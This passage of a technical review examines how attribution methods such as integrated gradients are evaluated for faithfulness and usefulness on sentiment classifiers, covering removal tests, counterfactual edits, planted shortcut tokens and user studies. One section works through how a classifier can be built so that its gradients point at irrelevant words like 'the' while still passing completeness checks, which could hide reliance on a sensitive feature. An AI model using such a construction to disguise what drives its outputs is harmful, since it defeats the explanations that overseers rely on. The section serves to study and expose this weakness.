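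In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose a substitute for the missing answers. They look for scores such that, for any two sets of words, removing the set with the higher total score changes the output at least as much as removing the other. They prove that such scores would be the best possible on ten common faithfulness tests at once, and they train a network to approximate the scores.

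The proof assumes that such scores exist, but for some simple classifiers they don't. Suppose that "awful" and "boring" are redundant and "slow" has a small effect of its own:

negativity = 0.7 × min(1, a + b) + 0.3 × s

Here a, b and s are 1 if the review contains "awful", "boring" and "slow" respectively. In a review with all three, removing "slow" lowers the output by 0.3 and removing "boring" doesn't lower it at all, so "slow" needs a higher score than "boring". But removing "awful" and "boring" together lowers the output by 0.7, while removing "awful" and "slow" lowers it by only 0.3, so the first pair needs a higher total. No three scores can meet both requirements, because the second would require "boring" to have a higher score than "slow".

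Reviews often make the same complaint twice, so many probably have no perfect list of scores. The tests can still show that one method does better than another, or better than chance, at a particular task.

### Removing the highest-scoring words

Most tests remove words and measure how the output changes. Comprehensiveness is how much the target score falls when we remove the highest-scoring words. Sufficiency is how much of the target score remains when we keep only those words.

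Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give opposite results. Suppose a test removes one word or keeps only one. If "awful" and "boring" are redundant, removing one changes nothing and keeping one preserves the full effect, so IG gets a comprehensiveness of 0 and perfect sufficiency. The results are reversed for "not" and "good", which have an effect only together. A poor result on either measure can therefore come from how the classifier combines words, even when no other scores would have done better.

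Deletion and insertion tests don't require choosing how many words to remove. A deletion test removes the words one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and averages the output along the way. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the words in the same order. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly in a deletion test and rise quickly in an insertion test.

Guo and colleagues ran both tests on two classifiers of IMDB movie reviews, an LSTM (an older recurrent network) and a small transformer. These are some of their results:

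| Method | LSTM, deletion (lower is better) | LSTM, insertion (higher is better) | Transformer, deletion | Transformer, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.167 | 0.832 | 0.307 | 0.766 |
| Occlusion | 0.169 | 0.832 | 0.210 | 0.760 |
| Plain gradient | 0.255 | 0.835 | 0.363 | 0.770 |
| LIME | 0.551 | 0.890 | 0.638 | 0.817 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.508 | 0.913 | 0.655 | 0.819 |

Occlusion blanks out one word at a time and records the change in the classifier's output. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered texts. On the LSTM, IG had the second-best deletion score of the nine methods in the full comparison, but it tied for the worst insertion score. On the transformer, it ranked fifth on deletion and sixth on insertion.

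Kernel SHAP's results raise doubts about the insertion test. Kernel SHAP used only ten altered versions of each review, although a review could have hundreds of tokens, so its ranking of the words should be close to random. Yet it had the best insertion score on both classifiers. Guo and colleagues didn't compare it with random scores, so we can't tell whether random scores would have done equally well.

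The paper summarises the ten tests by averaging each method's ranks. IG's average rank is 3.3 on the LSTM, second among nine methods, and 5.6 on the transformer, where it comes sixth. But several of the tests are nearly the same. Region perturbation and iterative removal of features give results within 0.004 of each other for every method on the LSTM, and both remove the highest-scoring words first, as the deletion test does. The average therefore counts one kind of evidence several times. The network that Guo and colleagues trained came first on both classifiers, which is not surprising, since its training rewarded agreement between scores and the effects of removal. The appendix also prints the same table for two different image classifiers, so at least one set of image results is wrong, and it would be good for someone to reproduce the text results.

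### How the method of removal changes the result

Removing the words scored as most important makes a review read unnaturally, and that alone may change the classifier's output. One precaution is to remove the same number of random words and compare the results.

Basu and Chakraborty built their test, ICE, around this comparison. They keep the highest-scoring 20 per cent of the tokens and remove the rest, then measure how much of the original output remains, relative to the output for an empty input. In their illustration, the probability of "positive" is 0.78 for the full sentence, 0.72 for the two words kept and 0.50 for an empty text, so the words preserve

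(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79 per cent

of the signal. They repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen words beat, so 50 per cent means no better than chance.

They also vary the method of removal. Deletion closes up the gaps. Infill replaces the removed tokens with tokens from other texts in the dataset, leaving out those that indicate a label, so the text keeps its length. The table shows win rates in per cent for seven language models, with the models' own attention weights as the word scores:

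| Model | SST-2, deletion | SST-2, infill | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, infill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 56.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 80.5 |

Infill gave lower win rates than deletion for six of the seven models on the short sentences of SST-2, but higher win rates for four models on the long IMDB reviews, including an increase of 23 points for Llama 3.1. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, while infill at least preserves its length. In a smaller test of GPT-2 on SST-2, a third method, which puts an "unknown" token in each gap, gave a win rate of 13 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for deletion.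 Win rates also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 43 to 73 per cent across five ways of asking GPT-2 for the sentiment.

IG isn't in this table because it needed too much memory for the larger models. Basu and Chakraborty tested it only on BERT and describe its results there as strong, which is generous for sentiment. On SST-2, IG's top words preserved 49 per cent of the signal, compared with 62 per cent for LIME and about 40 per cent for both attention and the plain gradient. On IMDB, IG's top words preserved 15 per cent, the lowest of the four methods, compared with 52 per cent for the plain gradient.

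IG did even worse on the significance test, where it didn't significantly beat random words on any example from either dataset. But the test is very strict. With 100 random sets per example, the smallest possible p-value (the estimated probability that random words would do at least as well) is 1/101. If the correction for multiple testing covers all 500 examples, at least 50 of them must reach this minimum before any counts as significant. In that case, IG could have beaten all 100 random sets on up to 49 examples and still have a significance rate of zero.

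### When a method scores well by keeping more words

Removing a word completely is a drastic change, and it ignores the size of the scores because only their order determines which words are removed. "Soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the scores as probabilities instead. If a word has a score of 0.9, the soft sufficiency test keeps it with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise sets its vector to zero. The soft comprehensiveness test removes it with a probability of 90 per cent.

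*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that this design rewards methods simply for giving every word a high score. Such methods keep most of the review, so the output hardly changes and the sufficiency result is good. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores got 0.132, better than the 0.089 for integrated gradients, but they kept an average of 80 words compared with 18.

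Their correction raises all the scores for a text to a power, which they choose so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. Suppose two methods score a text of four words, and we want to keep half of them:

| | Method A, before | Method A, after | Method B, before | Method B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "dull" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Score of each other word | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
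| Expected number of words kept | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The power is about 0.46 for method A and 2.5 for method B. Both methods rank the words in the same order throughout. Before the correction, method B has the advantage because it keeps more than twice as many words. Afterwards, method A has the advantage if "dull" is the word that matters, because it keeps that word more often. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and average the results.

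With this correction, IG beat random scores on sufficiency for both sentiment datasets and all three models, two with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. On the largest model, a version of Llama 3.1, IG had the best sufficiency of all the methods on both datasets. On comprehensiveness, it beat random scores in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, each time by a small margin.

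The same pattern appears in their ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which measure how often the label flips instead of how far the output moves. Higher numbers are better in the deletion columns, because removing important words should flip the label early, and lower numbers are better in the insertion columns, because the original label should return quickly.

| Model and data | Deletion, IG | Deletion, random | Insertion, IG | Insertion, random |
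|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SST-2 | 0.282 | 0.287 | 0.217 | 0.258 |
| Llama, IMDB | 0.169 | 0.177 | 0.128 | 0.172 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 0.301 | 0.290 | 0.207 | 0.265 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 0.173 | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0.185 |

IG's highest-scoring words were clearly better than random words at restoring the label, but removing them was usually no better than removing random words. Redundant cues in the reviews could explain only part of this, by making a few words enough for the label but none of them necessary. Attention weights scored 0.257 in the deletion test for Llama on IMDB, well above IG's 0.169, so there were better words to remove.

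How Huang and Chan computed the scores may also have contributed. They ran IG through Inseq with 16 steps and otherwise default settings. If those settings included Inseq's usual norm, the scores showed how strongly each word affected the label but not whether it counted for or against it. A word that counted strongly against the label would then have been among the first removed, and removing it would have raised the label's probability.

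Even with the correction, the altered inputs are unnatural, because a sentence with some vectors set to zero is unlike any real text. In Huang and Chan's plotted example, Llama on SST-2, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed at least half of the words. If the highest-scoring words were decisive, the advantage should be clearest when only a few words change. Huang and Chan aren't sure whether the model needs the surrounding words to do the task or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

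### Fluent edits instead of gaps

Another way to avoid odd inputs is to replace the important words with other words that make sense in the sentence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, turn this into a test of word scores. The procedure resembles MiCE, but here the quality of the edit is evidence about the scores:

1. Compute the word scores for a text and mask the highest-scoring 10 per cent of its tokens.
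2. Give the masked text and the opposite label to a second language model, the editor, which fills the gaps.
3. Run the classifier on the result.
4. If the label hasn't flipped, mask another 10 per cent and try again, up to 50 per cent.

A method counts as the most faithful if its scores let the editor flip the label with the fewest changes. The classifier was Gemma, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, in two versions. The fine-tuned version had further training on the dataset in question, while the instruction-tuned version could follow instructions but had no such training. Three language models served as editors.

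Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh first checked how often each kind of replacement produces out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike what the model normally sees. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the classifier found it less probable than 99 per cent of the original sentences. These are the percentages for SST-2 when IG chose the tokens:

| Replacement | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Fine-tuned Gemma |
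|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 97.8 | 0.4 |
| Unknown token | 99.3 | 3.4 |
| Erasing the token | 77.4 | 1.4 |
| Hiding the token from the attention | 65.8 | 0.0 |
| Words from an editor | 0.7 to 8.7 | 0.4 to 1.1 |

For the instruction-tuned model, nearly every masked sentence was abnormal, so a removal test would mostly have measured its reaction to strange text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to such changes, so the low figures for the fine-tuned model don't mean that the masked sentences were more natural. A T5 model trained on SST-2 may well behave similarly, but nobody seems to have measured it.

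The share of abnormal texts also depended on which method chose the tokens. With the instruction-tuned model, erasing tokens chosen by IG produced abnormal text 77 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for tokens chosen by gradient size. A removal test therefore doesn't compare the methods on equal terms, even if it removes the same number of words for each.

The main results were poor for IG. The table shows the percentage of labels that the editors managed to flip, averaged here over the three editors:

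| Source of the scores | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | Instruction-tuned, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 67.8 | 74.6 | 33.0 | 39.2 |
| Erasing each token | 53.5 | 58.7 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Gradient times input | 32.0 | 51.3 | 26.7 | 45.7 |
| IG | 19.8 | 35.3 | 23.7 | 45.3 |
| Kernel SHAP | 20.7 | 31.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |
| Random | 21.5 | 35.7 | 20.8 | 38.7 |

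For the fine-tuned model, IG was no more useful than random scores. IG also matched random scores in the average share of tokens masked on SST-2, at 45 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the size of the gradient. Each percentage comes from only 200 texts per editor, but a gap of more than 45 points between the gradient and IG is far too large to be chance.

It is less clear that IG itself is at fault. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, while the method's inventors recommend at least 20. They also started from zero vectors, and Gemma, like T5, rescales each token's vector before its first attention layer. As a result, much of the change in the model's output may happen very close to zero, where five evenly spaced points would miss it. They don't report the completeness gap, which would have shown whether this happened.

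The way they made the scores contrastive is another problem. They divided each logit's IG scores by their norm before subtracting one set from the other. In the example where the "negative" logit is 3d and the "positive" logit is c, ordinary subtraction gives "dull" +3 and "charming" −1. Dividing first gives +1 and −1, so the two words seem equally strong. Kernel SHAP was the only other method they treated this way, and it was also no better than random on the fine-tuned model. For the gradient, they computed the difference between the outputs directly.

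Apart from any errors, the test also suits the gradient better than IG because it measures where an edit would flip the label. In the redundancy and negation examples, the gradient predicted the effect of replacing a word better than IG did. But IG's scores had some use for the editors in *FitCF*, where IG outperformed the other methods on sentiment before the prompts included examples.

An editor can also distort the result. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that it may flip the label by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier. The label may also be easier to flip by filling some gaps than others. An editor can put "wonderful" or "dreadful" in a gap before a noun even if the original word was neutral, so a method that marked such places could do well without having found the words that the classifier relied on.

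### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build a classifier whose reasons they already know. They add a meaningless token to some training reviews and label all of those reviews "negative". After training, they check that inserting the token changes the classifier's prediction. A faithful method should then give that token the highest score. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol for text classifiers in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022). They found that some popular methods missed even very simple shortcuts, and that the results depended on the model and the task.

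A planted shortcut comes closer than any removal test to providing known correct scores, and it doesn't require damaged text. But it covers only one word, so it can't show whether the other words' scores are right. If a review also contains another cue, such as "awful", the classifier may use both, and we no longer know how much credit each should get. Putting the token into reviews whose other words are clearly positive reduces this problem.

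The greater difficulty is that the test needs a specially trained classifier. A planted token is usually a strong, simple cue, whereas an ordinary classifier combines many weak ones. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it, because there is little reason to trust a method on a real review if it can't find a single token that determines the label.

### Misleading gradients and favourite words

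The tests so far assume that nobody designed the classifier to mislead its users. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) showed that a classifier can be designed to do this. The paper combined a classifier with a second network that hardly affected the predictions but dominated the gradients, and could direct them towards irrelevant words such as "the".

IG averages gradients over many points, which may seem to protect it. An invented example shows that it doesn't. Take the logit difference 3d − c and add a third term:

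logit difference = 3d − c + 0.1 × sin(100 × (t − f))

Here t is 1 if the review contains "the", and f is 1 if it contains "film". A sine is always between −1 and 1, so the new term can never change the logit difference by more than 0.1. But its gradient for "the" is 10 × cos(100 × (t − f)). On the straight line from a baseline with neither word to a review with both, t and f are always equal, so the cosine is always 1 and the gradient is 10. The gradient for "film" is −10. For a review with all four words, IG gives these scores:

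| Word | Score in the original classifier | Score with the added term |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" | +3 | +3 |
| "charming" | −1 | −1 |
| "the" | 0 | +10 |
| "film" | 0 | −10 |
| Total | +2 | +2 |

The scores still add up to the correct total, so they pass the completeness check, and using more steps doesn't change them because the gradient is constant along the line. Anyone who looked at them would conclude that the classifier depended mainly on "the" and "film". Replacing "the" with a neutral word would reveal the error, because the logit difference would change by only about 0.05. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a term, but someone could add one deliberately to hide a classifier's reliance on, for example, a person's name.

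Gradients can favour irrelevant words even without manipulation. Basu and Chakraborty found that the plain gradient often gave the highest score to a function word at the start of the sentence. If the classifier really relied on such words, keeping them should preserve the output better than keeping random words. When they tested attention and the gradient with deletion, the win rate against random words was below 50 per cent in 18 of 56 combinations of method, model and dataset, mostly with the gradient. On SST-2, the gradient fell below 50 per cent for five of the seven models. In these cases the preference seems to be a fault of the method.

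These results don't show whether IG has the same bias. A zero baseline could create a different one, because IG multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline, which tends to give larger scores to tokens with long vectors. One could check for this by comparing the average score of each common word, and of each position, with the average effect of replacing the word.

### Where integrated gradients ranks

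The results for sentiment classifiers don't add up to a single ranking. The table counts random scores as a method where a study included them:

| Test | Classifier and data | Place of IG |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Guo and colleagues | LSTM, IMDB | 2nd of 9 |
| Deletion, Guo and colleagues | Transformer, IMDB | 5th of 9 |
| Insertion, Guo and colleagues | LSTM, IMDB | Tied for last of 9 |
| Insertion, Guo and colleagues | Transformer, IMDB | 6th of 9 |
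| Sufficiency, Basu and Chakraborty | BERT, SST-2 | 2nd of 4 |
| Sufficiency, Basu and Chakraborty | BERT, IMDB | Last of 4 |
| Corrected soft sufficiency, Huang and Chan | Llama 70B, SST-2 and IMDB | 1st of 8 on both |
| Corrected soft comprehensiveness, Huang and Chan | Llama 70B, SST-2 and IMDB | 3rd and 4th of 8 |
| Flips by an editor, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh | Fine-tuned Gemma, SST-2 and IMDB | No better than random |
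| Flips by an editor, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh | Instruction-tuned Gemma, IMDB | 2nd of 7 |

Averaging these rankings would be a mistake because the tests measure different things. Sufficiency measures whether the chosen words are enough to produce the label, while comprehensiveness and the editor's flips measure whether those words are necessary for it. IG's best results are mostly on sufficiency, as one might expect of a method that measures how the output builds up from a baseline, but its last place on IMDB with BERT shows that this pattern isn't reliable.

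The studies also tested slightly different versions of IG. They used five to 20 steps, where the papers report the number, and combined or rescaled the scores in different ways. The choice of baseline matters too. A low rank may therefore reflect the version tested more than IG in general.

Attribution methods often disagree about the same sentence. In a negative review that Huang and Chan examine, their own method highlights the phrase "very little positive", while others highlight "positive" or a word near it. This doesn't prove that one of the methods is wrong. "Positive" may raise the classifier's positive score by itself but lower it in this phrase, so methods that measure different effects can reasonably give the word different attribution scores. Replacing "very little" with "much" would show directly how the classifier treats the phrase.

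No published test appears to cover IG on a T5 sentiment classifier, and the variation in the table makes it risky to apply a result from another model. A small test of this case should use signed scores with a small completeness gap, replace the same number of words for every method, include randomly chosen words as a baseline, and repeat the comparison with at least two kinds of replacement. If IG beat random words with one kind of replacement but not another, the result would reflect the choice of replacement more than the faithfulness of the scores.

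## Whether the explanations help people predict the classifier

Word scores can describe a classifier accurately without helping the people who read them. Researchers usually test whether people predict the classifier's labels better after seeing explanations, a property known as simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people predict the label of a new text. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text, its label and an explanation, then predict the label of an edited version. In a third kind of test, people edit the text themselves to try to flip the label.

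Anyone can check the answers in all these tests by running the classifier, but there is no right answer to check a rating against. Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a label. On movie reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in participants' accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings were little guide to whether an explanation had helped.

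Several recent user studies still rely on such judgements. In *iFlip*, Wang and colleagues had people rate counterfactual texts. *CafGa* (2025) asked participants to choose the most helpful of three attributions, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had 167 people rate counterfactuals for tabular data. These results may matter to interface designers, but they don't show that anyone can predict the model's output.

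A prediction test can also be too easy. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a classifier's labels for beer reviews and news stories while looking at explanations that included how much each concept counted towards each class. They could do well just by picking the class with the highest total. In the better studies, participants predict labels after the explanation has been removed, or see an explanation for one text and predict the label of another.

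### Editing hotel reviews to change the label

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked 173 crowdworkers to flip the labels of two classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only about 60 per cent accurate at this task, so they have few firm ideas about which words should matter. The classifiers were a linear model with 87.8 per cent accuracy and BERT with 89.8 per cent.

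Each participant had 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed the classifier's label, then had three minutes to edit the text while the screen showed how each change affected the classifier's confidence. The edits had to preserve the reviewer's experience of the hotel, but participants could, for example, replace "My husband and I" with "We". During practice but not the test, some groups also saw highlighted words, and the highlights changed as they edited.

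The linear model's highlights showed its own weights. For BERT, one group saw LIME scores and another saw IG scores. Two more groups saw the weights of a second linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT, and one of these also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label. The figures are percentages:

| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses | Labels flipped in practice | Labels flipped in the test |
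|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 |
| BERT, none | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| BERT, IG | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| BERT, weights of the imitator | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| BERT, weights and word lists | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, which stayed close to chance. Even the exact weights of the linear model didn't help, although they fully determine its labels. Adding up dozens of small weights is presumably too hard for people to do in their heads.

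IG helped people edit reviews while they could see its highlights. They flipped the classifier's decision on almost five of the 20 practice reviews on average, compared with three for the group without highlights. In the test, their advantage was about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. LIME didn't help in either phase.

The linear model's weights had a much larger effect during practice, but they hardly changed the number of flips in the test. People shown the weights did lower the model's confidence by 3 points more than people shown no explanation. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5 per cent level, but their table shows it as significant only at the 10 per cent level, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.2 to 6.0.

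The largest lasting benefit came from the imitator's weights together with the word lists. Oddly, people learned more about BERT from a simpler model's weights than from explanations computed from BERT itself. One likely reason is that the imitator gives a word the same weight in every review, so people could learn that weight once and apply it to other reviews. An IG score is a local explanation, so it applies to only one review.

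### Teaching a student model

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) uses student models in place of people, who can study only a few dozen examples before they tire. The students learn to imitate a teacher model, a BERT classifier of IMDB movie reviews. Each student trains on reviews with the teacher's labels and the 10 per cent of tokens that an attribution method scored highest. It does not get these tokens after training. If the scores carry useful information, the student should agree with the teacher more often on new reviews.

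The students used the highlights in one of two ways. Some learned to direct their attention towards the highlighted tokens, while others learned to predict which tokens the method had highlighted, as a second task. The table shows agreement with the teacher, in per cent, for a BERT student trained the first way on 1,000 reviews and an LSTM student trained the second way on 4,000:

| Highlighted tokens | BERT student | LSTM student |
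|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 71.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 75.8 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 77.1 |
| IG | 92.6 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 78.1 |

Across all students, Pruthi and colleagues rank attention first and IG among the next best. This is one of IG's better results, but random highlights also raised the LSTM student's agreement by 4.7 points, compared with 7.7 for IG. More than half of IG's gain may therefore have come from having a second task to learn, regardless of what was highlighted.

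The results didn't hold for people. Pruthi and colleagues showed each of 30 crowdworkers 40 movie reviews with explanations, then tested how well they could predict the classifier's output on 20 more without them. The workers were right 69 per cent of the time after seeing attention highlights, 68 per cent after LIME and 75 per cent after random highlights. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the study didn't test IG. A student model can learn a weak pattern from thousands of reviews, but a person would probably miss the same pattern in 40.

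Later work often uses a language model to make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanation. This seems especially likely with sentiment, since a language model that reads "tedious" can guess "negative" without any highlights. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a language model to predict another model's answers to altered questions. Telling it the most influential sentence helped more than adding influential tokens, and rewriting the explanation in fluent prose gave only very small gains. Identifying the most influential sentence is of little use for SST-2, where the entire review is usually one sentence.

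### Highlights compared with counterfactual examples

Hase and Bansal tested both kinds of explanation on the same movie-review classifier. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some saw LIME's weights for five words, and others saw a "decision boundary" explanation. This explanation changes a review one word at a time until the label flips and shows the classifier's score at each step.

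The students predicted the classifier's labels before and after seeing explanations. The classifier had mislabelled half of the reviews in the test, so a student who just judged the sentiment would score 50 per cent. Accuracy averaged 62.7 per cent before the explanations, then rose by 1.0 point with LIME and fell by 1.9 points with the counterfactual path. The margins of error were about 10 and 13 points, so the experiment doesn't show which is better or rule out a moderate benefit from either.

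One example from the study shows why both kinds of explanation can fail. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. LIME gave weights below 0.04 to all five words it listed, including the three that changed, so a reader would expect the label to stay positive. The counterfactual path ended at a different negative sentence, with "sappy" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changes. It showed that the label could flip, but people still had to guess whether "teary" would have the same effect as "sappy". Participants saw various kinds of explanation, and only 7 of their 13 responses were correct.

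*ALMANACS* (2023) compared IG with counterfactual examples, attention and written justifications on two language models, one of them based on Flan-T5. Averaged over all topics, none of the four kinds of explanation improved predictions over no explanation. The study tested methods closer to the ones in this report than Hase and Bansal's did, but because a machine made the predictions, it shares the weakness of other automated tests and doesn't directly measure whether explanations help people.

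A benefit may also be hard to show for sentiment, because people can already read a review and guess its label. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures how much explanations could improve people's decisions about the texts themselves, and finds that in sentiment classification they add almost nothing to what people can do without them. In a study of fake reviews, explanations did improve people's decisions, but so did highlighting words at random. Without a random control, researchers could easily credit such an improvement to the attribution method.

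### How people misread coloured words

Even if the scores are right, people may misread the colours that represent them. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed people sentences with each word in a shade of red and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word had been to the model. The answer was already on the screen, since a darker shade meant a higher score.

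Schuff and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, 50 people rated words in English reviews with random scores. In the second, 25 people did the same for German sentences and a fact-checking task. In the third, 60 people rated words with IG scores from an SST-2 model. Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings in the first experiment, so people broadly understood the display. But word length also affected the ratings in all three. In the first experiment, rated importance rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that longer words seem more important because their coloured boxes are larger. For example, the box behind "tiresome" would be twice as wide as the one behind "dull", even if both words had the same score.

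A word's position in the sentence had a significant effect only in the German experiment. The order in which people saw the sentences affected their ratings in the first two experiments, with ratings rising during the session. People also compared words with their neighbours instead of reading each colour on a fixed scale. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of word length and display order on Wikipedia sentences, with both random and SHAP scores.

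Some participants relied on their own reading instead of the colour. One gave a full stop a 3 although it was red, because they couldn't see why it would be important. In the first experiment, participants also rated words with strong sentiment higher than their colours justified, which would make a sentiment classifier look more sensible than it is. But this effect wasn't significant with the IG scores.

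Replacing the colours with a bar above each word removed the effect of word length, because every bar had the same width, but most of the other distortions remained. Schuff and colleagues also tried adjusting the colours to cancel the biases they had measured. This removed the effect of display order but distorted the ratings of long and short words in a new way. For most readers, bars are probably the safer choice.

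### Using highlights to decide what to test

A good defence of highlights against these results is that people who can run the classifier don't have to predict its output from the highlights alone. They can use the scores just to choose which words to replace, much as MiCE uses gradients, and then see how the classifier responds.

The practice phase of Arora and colleagues' experiment is close to a controlled test of this. Every group could edit the review and watch the classifier respond, so the groups differed only in what else they saw. Adding IG raised the share of flipped labels by 8.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 16.9). This is decent evidence that IG can help people find effective edits, at least for one BERT model. The benefit disappeared in the test, but that matters less here because someone using the two methods together would keep the highlights on.

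The quality of the highlights also seems to matter. No group saw random highlights, but LIME offers a comparison. For their first substitution, people chose one of the top fifth of highlighted words 67 per cent of the time with LIME and 51 per cent with IG. They followed LIME more closely but gained nothing from it, so IG probably helped by doing more than directing attention to a few words.

Showing people several explanations together did not clearly help them predict the classifier in Hase and Bansal's study. When participants saw LIME's weights, a counterfactual edit and two other explanations, their accuracy at predicting its output on movie reviews rose by 3.8 points, with a margin of error of 11. They couldn't try edits of their own.

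Cheng and colleagues built software that combines the two methods, using Kernel SHAP to compute word-group scores, and observed eight people using it. The participants had 20 minutes to work out why GPT-3.5 had given a particular answer. All eight looked at the scores first. Most then searched the edited texts for small changes that altered the answer, and several used the edited texts to check their own hypotheses. One discovered that removing two apparently irrelevant pieces of text made the model answer wrongly. But two participants found the scores hard to interpret, and the study had no comparison group working without the scores, so we don't know whether the scores made anyone faster or more accurate.

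Neither experiment shows whether people understand the classifier correctly. Flipping a label takes only one successful edit, and a person can find it while being wrong about why it worked. A stronger test would let one group use substitutions alone and another use substitutions with integrated gradients, then ask both to predict how the classifier would label edits they hadn't tried.
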